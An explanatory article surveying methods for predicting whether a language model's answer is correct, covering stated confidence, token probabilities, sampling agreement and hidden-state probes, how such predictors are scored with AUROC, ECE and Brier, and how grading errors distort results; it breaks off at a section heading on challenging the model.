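# Predicting Whether a Language Model's Answer Is Right from Its Stated Confidence and Its Replies to Follow-up Questions

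## What is predicted and how the prediction is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by producing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers have looked for ways to tell them apart without looking up the correct answer. Some methods use only what the model writes, either its own estimate of how sure it is or its replies to follow-up questions. Others use the numbers the model computes internally. The field goes by several names, including confidence estimation, uncertainty quantification and hallucination detection.

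The task involves a question x, the model's answer a, a label y that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a score s between 0 and 1 that is meant to estimate P(y = 1). The method computes s without y, which is used afterwards to check the score. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) call any system that produces such a score a correctness model, whether it is a prompt, a small classifier or a second language model.

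Predicting whether a particular answer is right is a different task from predicting a model's average accuracy. A score of 70% on a test does not show which answers were right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors of this kind, illustrates the difference with two systems, each a model paired with a predictor. The first model answers 66% of questions correctly, and its predictor's average squared error is 0.132. The second answers 50% correctly, and its predictor's error is 0.029. The second pair is better for someone who can tolerate few mistakes, because more of its answers can be accepted safely. Predictability alone is not enough, though, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

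When the score is low, the system usually abstains, passes the question to a person, or sends it to another model that is more likely to get it right. Abstaining can greatly reduce the error rate on the questions the model still answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model (one of Alibaba's open models) was wrong on 43.9% of English medical questions overall, but on only 9.8% of the fifth of questions where its confidence was highest. On Arabic questions, the same procedure reduced the error rate only from 57.0% to 35.4%.

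### Where a score comes from

The score that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already produces while writing the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that longer answers get lower scores because every factor is below 1. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and ten give 0.35, although the model was equally sure at every step. Perplexity, a related measure, removes most of this effect by averaging over the tokens. Token probabilities also reflect doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the fact, because one fact can be stated in many ways.

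Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. The user may ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, one of a few labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea", or a choice between answering and passing under a stated penalty for errors. All three formats work in an ordinary chat window.

P(True) also prompts the model, giving it the question and a proposed answer and asking it to say "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "yes", rather than anything in the text of its reply. This scale is finer than the round numbers that models tend to write.

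P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is predicted before the model generates an answer. Kadavath and colleagues used both P(IK) and P(True) in their 2022 paper. A predictor of this type receives only the question x, so it can learn that a model is weak on, say, organic chemistry, but it cannot detect that a particular answer looks odd. It saves computation when it is used to avoid generating answers that would be discarded.

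Sampling agreement is measured by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the answers coincide. If seven of ten answers are Glasgow, two are York and one is Leeds, the agreement score for Glasgow is 0.7. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Glasgow" and "the city of Glasgow" count as one, and then computes −Σ p log p over the shares of the groups. With natural logarithms, the 7–2–1 split gives 0.80, ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times the computation of one, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look certain.

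Replies to follow-up questions are a broader kind of evidence. After the model answers, one can ask whether it is sure, tell it that it is wrong, or ask for related facts and check whether they are consistent with the answer. A single reply may carry little information, so the QueRE method asks many such questions and trains a small classifier on the replies.

A probe makes its prediction from a hidden state rather than from the conversation. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that one layer of the model computes at one token. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a typical design in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They took the state h just before the first token of the final answer, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3-14B, and fitted a logistic regression s = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They fitted the weights w and the constant b on about 10,000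 answers to trivia questions, each labeled right or wrong.

These sources differ in what they demand of the user:

| Source of the score | Labelled examples | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | No | Text only |
| P(True) | No, though training on them is an option | Probability of "yes" |
| P(IK) | Usually | Text only if another model predicts; otherwise internal states or output probabilities |
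| Sampling agreement | No | Text only; some versions of semantic entropy use output probabilities |
| Replies to follow-up questions | Yes, if a classifier combines them | Text, or the probabilities of the replies |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | Internal states |

Access between black-box and white-box is awkward in practice because some commercial interfaces return the probabilities of a few tokens and others return none. Without these probabilities, a user has to estimate the probability of "yes" by asking repeatedly. The column on labels also slightly understates what the untrained methods need, since anyone who wants 0.8 to mean "right eight times in ten" will usually need some labelled answers to adjust the scale.

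### Four ways to score the predictor

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by ten leaves AUROC unchanged. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, whatever the model's accuracy, which allows comparisons between strong and weak models.

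AUROC depends on which answers are paired. When answers to many questions are pooled, a predictor can score well by detecting which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Xi and colleagues separated these abilities by sampling ten answers to each question. Their probe on Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.650 when they compared only answers to the same question, and a pooled AUROC of 0.948 on the trivia questions it was trained for. AUROC also requires a fair number of errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could not report an AUROC for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna on one set of examination questions because the models made so few mistakes. This problem will grow as models improve.

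Expected calibration error, or ECE, ignores ranking and asks whether the numbers mean what they say. Sort the answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin b take the gap between the mean score s̄_b and the share of right answers ȳ_b, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s̄_b − ȳ_b|

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the bins and the sample size. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but with the same probe and model, ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 across ten random subsets of 500. Small differences in ECE between small studies therefore mean little.

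The Brier score is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (s − y)², and it responds to both ranking and calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared, Σ (n_b / n)(s̄_b − ȳ_b)². A lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is Σ (n_b / n)(ȳ_b − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall share of right answers. It is large when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones, and zero when every bin has the same share of right answers. Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), does not depend on the predictor. The split is exact when all scores within a bin are equal and approximate otherwise.

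Uncertainty is also the Brier score that a predictor would get by always giving the average accuracy, which makes it a useful baseline. This baseline depends on how hard the questions are, so Brier scores are not directly comparable across datasets of different difficulty. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions written to be hard, Qwen3-14B was right only about 7% of the time, and the uncertainty term was 0.061. The probe of Xi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.076 there, which is worse than that baseline, even though it is much lower than the probe's 0.177 on the easier NQ-open questions.

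Someone who has to decide which answers to release will care more about coverage at a fixed error rate. Under the usual definitions, set out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), a system answers only when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The reported result is the largest coverage that keeps risk below a limit such as 5% or 10%. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), letting a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model check its own answers to school science questions raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% under a likelihood-based baseline to 46.3%. Comparing the same two predictors at a fixed coverage of 80% makes the improvement look much smaller, with error falling from 36.9% to 27.1%.

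All four measures require a score for every answer, but stated confidence is often missing or unreadable. Qwen3-14B gave a readable number for 98% of its answers on Xi and colleagues' trivia set but only 72% on NQ-open. A comparison that drops answers without a score may test two predictors on different questions.

### Ten answers, two predictors

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly. Predictor A gives every answer a score of 0.70. Predictor B gives each right answer 0.95 and each wrong answer 0.85.

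| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE (bins of width 0.1) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.2185 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Coverage at 5% error | 0 | 0.70 |

A gives all ten answers a score of 0.70, so they fall in one bin. Seven of the ten are right, which matches the score, so A is perfectly calibrated. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21.

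B's scores fall into two bins. The seven answers in the upper bin score 0.95 and are all correct, a gap of 0.05. The three in the lower bin score 0.85 and are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. If the bins were twice as wide, all ten answers would fall into one bin, with a mean score of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.70, and ECE would drop to 0.22 even though the predictor had not changed. With the original two bins, B's resolution is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21, the most any predictor could achieve on these answers.

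A scores better than B on ECE and even on the Brier score. Yet B gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, while A gives all ten answers the same confidence. Replacing B's 0.95 with 1 and its 0.85 with 0 would reduce both its reliability term and its Brier score to zero. No such replacement can improve A, because any rule applied to its scores would still give all ten answers the same score, and the best single score is the 0.70 they already have.

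In real use, the new labels have to come from other answers whose correctness is already known. The common methods (Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling) fit a smooth or stepwise curve that maps old scores to new ones, and the curve stays accurate only if new questions resemble those used to fit it.

B's miscalibrated scores can do harm until someone relabels them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures utility as coverage × (1 − risk − τ), where τ is the threshold for answering. In effect, a right answer adds 1 − τ, a wrong one subtracts τ, and an abstention adds nothing. If τ is 0.8, predictor A never reaches the threshold, so the system answers nothing and its utility is 0. B's raw scores all exceed the threshold, so the system answers everything and its utility is 1 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.8) = −0.1. After relabelling, the system answers only the seven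 questions it gets right, and its utility is 0.7 × (1 − 0 − 0.8) = 0.14. Calibration matters most when someone fixes the threshold in advance and takes the stated confidence at face value.

Both types appear in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three scores on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters that answered 28% of them correctly. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had the lowest ECE at 0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The ECE of stated confidence was low largely because its values stayed near the average, much as predictor A's do. In the rheumatology study, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1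 was closer to predictor B, with an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. Readers can't tell which type a paper has found if it reports only ECE or only AUROC.

### Deciding which answers are right

In practice, thousands of answers need a label y, and a program almost always assigns it. For multiple-choice letters and plain numbers, the program can require an exact match. For names and short facts, it can compare the answer with a list of accepted forms, but this will miss some correct answers (a simple example is "USA" when the list has only "United States of America"). For free text, researchers now mostly have another language model judge the answer, given the question and a reference answer.

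A grader that errs at random does limited damage. Suppose a fraction u of the answers it marks right really are right, a fraction v of those it marks wrong really are wrong, and its slips have nothing to do with the score. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When u and v are both 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77. Every predictor's measured AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the predictors stays the same.

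Santilli and colleagues proved that AUROC can be distorted in either direction when the grader's errors and the predictor's scores share a cause. Their main example is answer length. Many older studies graded with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and called an answer wrong if its overlap with the reference fell below a cut-off such as 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one word in nine matches, so the overlap score is 0.2 and the grader marks a correct answer wrong. Sequence probability also gives long answers a low score, so it appears to have predicted an error that the model didn't make.

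Changing the grader can greatly change a predictor's measured performance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) kept the predictors and answers fixed and changed only the grader. For Mistral-7B on NQ-open, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L but 0.584, close to chance, with a judge model. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed (0.709 and 0.700). Across four models and four datasets, Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone competed well with other predictors under word-overlap graders but came last under judge models.

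Exact matching of numbers and option letters closes off this route, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues for its own tests, but formatting can still affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors. In each, the program had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), any answer the grader could not parse is labelled incorrect, so a probe that had only learned to recognise garbled endings would get some credit.

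An extreme case comes from a study of misleading hints, not of confidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a synthetic test in which a grading error made wrong hints appear to have a huge effect. The grader accepted 154 of 400 answers without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong one. Every rejected response held the correct answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the grader did not expect. Once they deleted the marker, all 800 were right. If the 400 answers without a hint had been used to test confidence predictors with the original grades, a rule that checked for the marker would have had an AUROC of 1.

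Judge models are currently the best option for grading free-text answers, but they make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues found that judge models agreed with human labels on 450 answers better than word-overlap and similarity measures did. Xi and colleagues audited 200 of their judge's verdicts by reading every case that string matching had flagged and ten that it had not. They found one real mistake, a mix-up between two South African football stadiums. A predictor is also likely to make mistakes on obscure names, so even rare judging errors may not be independent of the predictor's score. The risk is greater if the same model is both judge and predictor, since it may accept the same misconception in both roles.

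The scoring also needs a rule for refusals. Xi and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and *The Illusion of Progress* does the same. That is reasonable for measuring how often a model helps, but it makes some predictions easy, because "I don't know" plainly will not match the reference.

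## Asking the model once how confident it is

The method that needs the least computation is to let the model answer, ask it once how likely the answer is to be right, and use its reply unchanged as the score. Researchers have tried this on many models since 2022, and how well it appears to work depends heavily on whether they measured calibration or ranking.

### The early studies, 2022–2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used pretrained models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as chat assistants. The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and found that the larger models were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the model only had to give a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above"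 hurt both accuracy and calibration. Having the model judge one proposed answer at a time worked better, so they used that format for P(True).

They then computed P(True) for answers the model itself had sampled. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50% and calibration was poor. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a lot on short answers, but less on computer programs and worked maths problems. That version is not strictly a single question about a single answer, because the prompt also shows whether the five samples agree.

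With these aids, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. But Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers written by smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model sorting them. A model's own mistakes are hard for it to identify, almost by construction, because it only writes answers to which it assigns a fair probability.

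P(IK), the prediction made before any answer exists, was a trained predictor from the start. The researchers considered having the model write a percentage in reply to the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but early experiments showed no major gains from it. Instead they attached an extra numerical output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict with it. For each training question they sampled 30 answers, and the share that were right served as the target. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on four kinds of task, then tested both on all of them, along with school maths problems that neither had trained on:

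| Test questions | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

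The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its scores were poorly calibrated, which is why the Brier score fell so far once arithmetic was added to the training data. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. So on unfamiliar tasks the model kept some ability to rank questions, though how much varied widely, and it often lost its calibration.

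P(IK) also depended on what else was in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model's score was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for solving a maths problem also raised the score, though wrong hints raised it less than correct ones.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with different training text, then compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions only model A got right, A averaged 0.463 and model B averaged 0.409. On those only B got right, A averaged 0.408 and B averaged 0.477. Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but a gap of about six points is small,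 and general difficulty could account for most of the rest of the signal.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had to train GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence, either as a number or as one of five words. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. As they point out, this rule might give 10 × 10 = 100 a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that learned these labels perfectly would recognise hard types of question without being able to tell which of its answers to them were wrong.

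Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, GPT-3 was much more accurate than on the training questions (median accuracy 65% against 21%). Its written confidence numbers had a Brier score of 0.220, better than a single constant chosen on the training set (0.341) and a version trained to give the probability of "true" (0.337). On multiplication and division, the written numbers scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than both the "true" version (0.117) and the untrained probability of the answer itself (0.104). The study showed that a model could express a usable confidence in words, but not that this was the best way to measure its confidence.

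By 2023 most people were using chat assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that this training made a model's answer probabilities badly overconfident, although a single temperature adjustment mostly corrected this. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the confidence a chat model states in writing is better calibrated than those probabilities, without any further training. Several of the companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers, which makes their baseline a form of sampling agreement.

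Their results are well known for the drop in calibration error, but they also measured how accuracy changes as a system answers only its more confident questions. The area under that curve rewards good ranking, though unlike AUROC it also rises with the model's accuracy. On 1,000 trivia questions, using the simplest prompt that asks for one answer and its probability, the two measures gave different pictures:

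| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | Accuracy–coverage area, ten samples | Accuracy–coverage area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

ECE fell for all five models, but the area shrank for three of them. Part of that shrinkage may come from lower accuracy rather than worse confidence estimates, since the baseline chose the most common of ten answers and the stated-confidence method had only one. Even so, the table does not show that stated confidence was generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

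The largest calibration gains came from asking for several guesses with a probability for each. On science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 with ten samples, 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its ECE was still 0.198 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues also found that plain numbers worked at least as well as verbal labels such as "almost certain", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

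*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported both AUROC and ECE for five models, which were asked for an answer and a confidence on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law, ethics and similar subjects. The stated confidences were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC, at 0.627, and the other four models scored between 0.513 and 0.564. Average ECE fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. GPT-4's stated confidence was therefore far less inflated than GPT-3's, but it was only moderately better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

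They then compared the plain prompt with four alternatives. One asked the model to reason step by step before giving its answer and confidence. Another, self-probing, showed the model its answer in a fresh chat and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. A third asked for a confidence at each step of the reasoning and multiplied them, so ten steps at 95% would give about 60%. The last asked for several guesses with probabilities, as Tian and colleagues had done. Self-probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, but no prompt was best in every case. Most of the prompts reduced ECE more than they raised AUROC.

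Asking several times helped more than rewording the question. On five datasets, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.564, against 0.730 for agreement among five sampled answers. The increase was from 0.548 to 0.927 on school maths, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions. Planting misleading suggestions in the prompt and checking whether the answer changed averaged 0.696, no better than sampling again. These results conflict less than they first appear to with those of Tian and colleagues, who found an advantage for stated confidence in ECE on factual questions. Xiong and colleagues also found similar ECE for the several-guesses prompt (0.178) and five samples (0.187). The clear advantage of sampling was in AUROC, and it was largest where wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers.

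### The ceiling effect

Xiong and colleagues also found a case in which a model's calibration improved but its confidence lost all ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.310 and an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose to 93.6% and it gave 100% confidence to every answer. ECE fell to 0.064, the difference between 100% and 93.6%, and AUROC fell to 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence.

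Small chat models routinely state very high confidence, even though many of their answers are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-distilled lines 524 trivia questions. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence percentage. On average, 91.7% of a model's readable replies gave a confidence of 95% or more, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. The models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

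How much harm this does to AUROC depends on which answers fall below the ceiling. Suppose a model uses only two values, high and low. If r is the share of right answers that get the high value and w the share of wrong answers that get it, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (r − w)/2

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 65 right and 35 wrong, and scores 92 of them at the high value and eight below it. In the best case, all eight low scores belong to wrong answers, so r = 1, w = 27/35 and AUROC is 0.61. If right and wrong answers get low scores at the same rate, r equals w and AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so a very accurate model can still have a useless confidence score. A model with only six errors in 100 could get an AUROC near 1, but only if its eight low scores included all or nearly all of those errors.

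Cacioli's models had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, so the clustering of scores at the top weakened the ranking without removing it. He classified all seven models as invalid, using a screening test adapted from clinical questionnaires. But the test first splits the scores at 50% and rejects any model with more than 95% of its scores on one side. A model that gave 100% to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one would fail, despite a perfect AUROC. The AUROCs are the better guide here, and they are still poor. Because around nine in ten answers score at the top, a system also has little choice of threshold and can only accept nearly all answers or reject nearly all of them.

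He also tried a scale of ten verbal classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain", but with this scale five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The instruction asked the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", which may have led many models to stop answering the question properly. The failure is therefore weak evidence about verbal scales in general. The study's findings are also limited because it used one dataset, one short prompt for each scale, and decoding that always picks the most probable token.

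Information about whether an answer is right can be present elsewhere in the output. In a second study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B and found 97.7% of its stated confidence values at the ceiling, with an AUROC of 0.554. First-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701. Training the model to state its confidence differently can close part of this gap. In the seven-model study, too, the average confidence across models was lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50, even though each model rarely gave a value below the ceiling.

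Larger models can also give nearly the same confidence for every question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode off, gave a confidence of exactly 100 on more than 98% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Its stated confidence varied enough to be useful when it was asked to choose one of ten labelled classes instead. The labelled scale did not disrupt the task as it had for the smaller models, possibly because the model was asked for its confidence in a separate step after answering.

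### Frontier and reasoning models

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 trivia items, 500 user-written problems from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles. Kale asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem before letting it reason and answer freely. He then showed it the result and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

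| Model and questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

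Asking afterwards usually gave the better ranking, as expected, since the model can then take into account what it wrote. But the 95% intervals on these AUROCs are about ±0.05 to ±0.09, and only Claude's gain on maths clearly exceeds them. On logic puzzles, Claude's confidence was worse on both measures after it had answered. Kale also reports that confidence stayed high after hallucinated answers, which are the ones a user would most want to detect by asking afterwards.

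The calibration errors are large for models of this generation. When asked after answering, GPT-5.4 had Brier scores of 0.330 on maths and 0.313 on logic, and Claude had 0.456 on logic. All three are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always stating 50% confidence. Their AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.75, however, so stated confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, and recalibration could have made use of that ranking. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the grading. Kale put no format requirements on the answers and then graded them with each benchmark's matching procedure, which could have marked some correct answers as wrong.

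The after-answer AUROCs in the table average about 0.71, compared with GPT-4's 0.627 in the 2023 tests by Xiong and colleagues. That suggests some progress, but the question sets differ so much that the comparison is weak. The models' accuracy has improved more than their ability to flag their own errors.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language with much less online text than English, and calibration stayed broadly similar. Calibration was much worse on 201 new Marathi questions about local events. Stated confidence was less reliable when the model lacked knowledge, which is when a warning would be most useful, than when only the language changed.

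Kumaran, at Google DeepMind, tested a wider range of models, though most were older. Four answered without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four reasoned at length before answering (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). The questions included a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and, for the reasoning models, free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely difficult. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The reasoning models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%.

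For the models without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option letter was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a label and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. This limits what we can conclude from Tian and colleagues, who preferred stated confidence mostly because it was better calibrated. The advantage disappeared for reasoning models, where stated confidence beat the token probability in four of the seven comparisons that had both. This is probably because a reasoning model has already reached its answer in the text before the option letter, so the probability of that one token reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

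Kumaran mainly wanted to know what a model's stated confidence measures. After recording an answer and a confidence, he showed the model its answer again and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The token probability showed no such gap.

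Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it contained only information about correctness. If a model's confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever that estimate was below 70%, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To address this, Kumaran took the part of stated confidence that a linear fit on token probability could not explain, and tested it separately in the four models without reasoning. This remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The argument depends on token probability being a good stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions without reasoning, where token probability was the strongest predictor he had. It was a weaker predictor in the reasoning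 models, which makes the argument weaker for them.

If he is right, a stated confidence of 95% partly reflects how readily the model will stand by its answer. That readiness is related to whether the answer is right, since every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But the difference was often modest, ranging from 3 to 22 percentage points for the models without reasoning and from 5 to 26 for those with it.

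### Calibration figures and what a single reply can show

Published confidence results are hard to compare because papers use different measures, sometimes deliberately. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC on the grounds that self-reported numbers are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both AUROC and ECE, which is the safer choice.

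Ghosh and colleagues, who found the large advantage in resolution for sampling agreement, had preregistered a prediction about calibration. They expected sampling agreement to be better calibrated than an internal signal, and the internal signal to be better calibrated than stated confidence. The prediction failed because the three ECEs on their full test set, 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, were too close to separate statistically.

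GPT-6 Sol made too few errors for *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* to report an AUROC. Having so few errors also makes a low ECE less informative, since on an easy examination it may only show that the model always states high confidence and is nearly always right. Testing whether a frontier model is less confident in its wrong answers requires harder questions, or many more of them.

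All of these tests also use single questions, so they don't show how well an agent, a model that carries out a long task with tools, can predict its own success. Before the task starts, the outcome depends on files the agent has not opened and tools that may fail. Afterwards, the agent has to judge a long series of actions rather than one answer, and there may be no short reference answer to grade the work against.

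In question answering, asking for confidence once shows how useful the raw reply is for that model, prompt and kind of question. An AUROC of 0.55 is good reason not to build an abstention rule on the reply, but the model may still have information that the reply left out. Gemma 3 4B's token entropy ranked its trivia answers much better than its stated percentage did, and for Kumaran's Gemma 4 31B, changing the scale restored variation that a numerical question had hidden. Measuring how much a stated percentage leaves out requires a second measurement on the same answers, either from the model's internal numbers or from its reply to a different question.

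## Challenging and cross-examining the model after it answers

A challenge or further question helps predict whether an answer is correct only if the model reacts differently after right answers than after wrong ones. Several well-known experiments with such follow-ups were designed to measure something else, so their results must be rearranged to show whether the model's reactions differ in this way.

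### Disputing the answer

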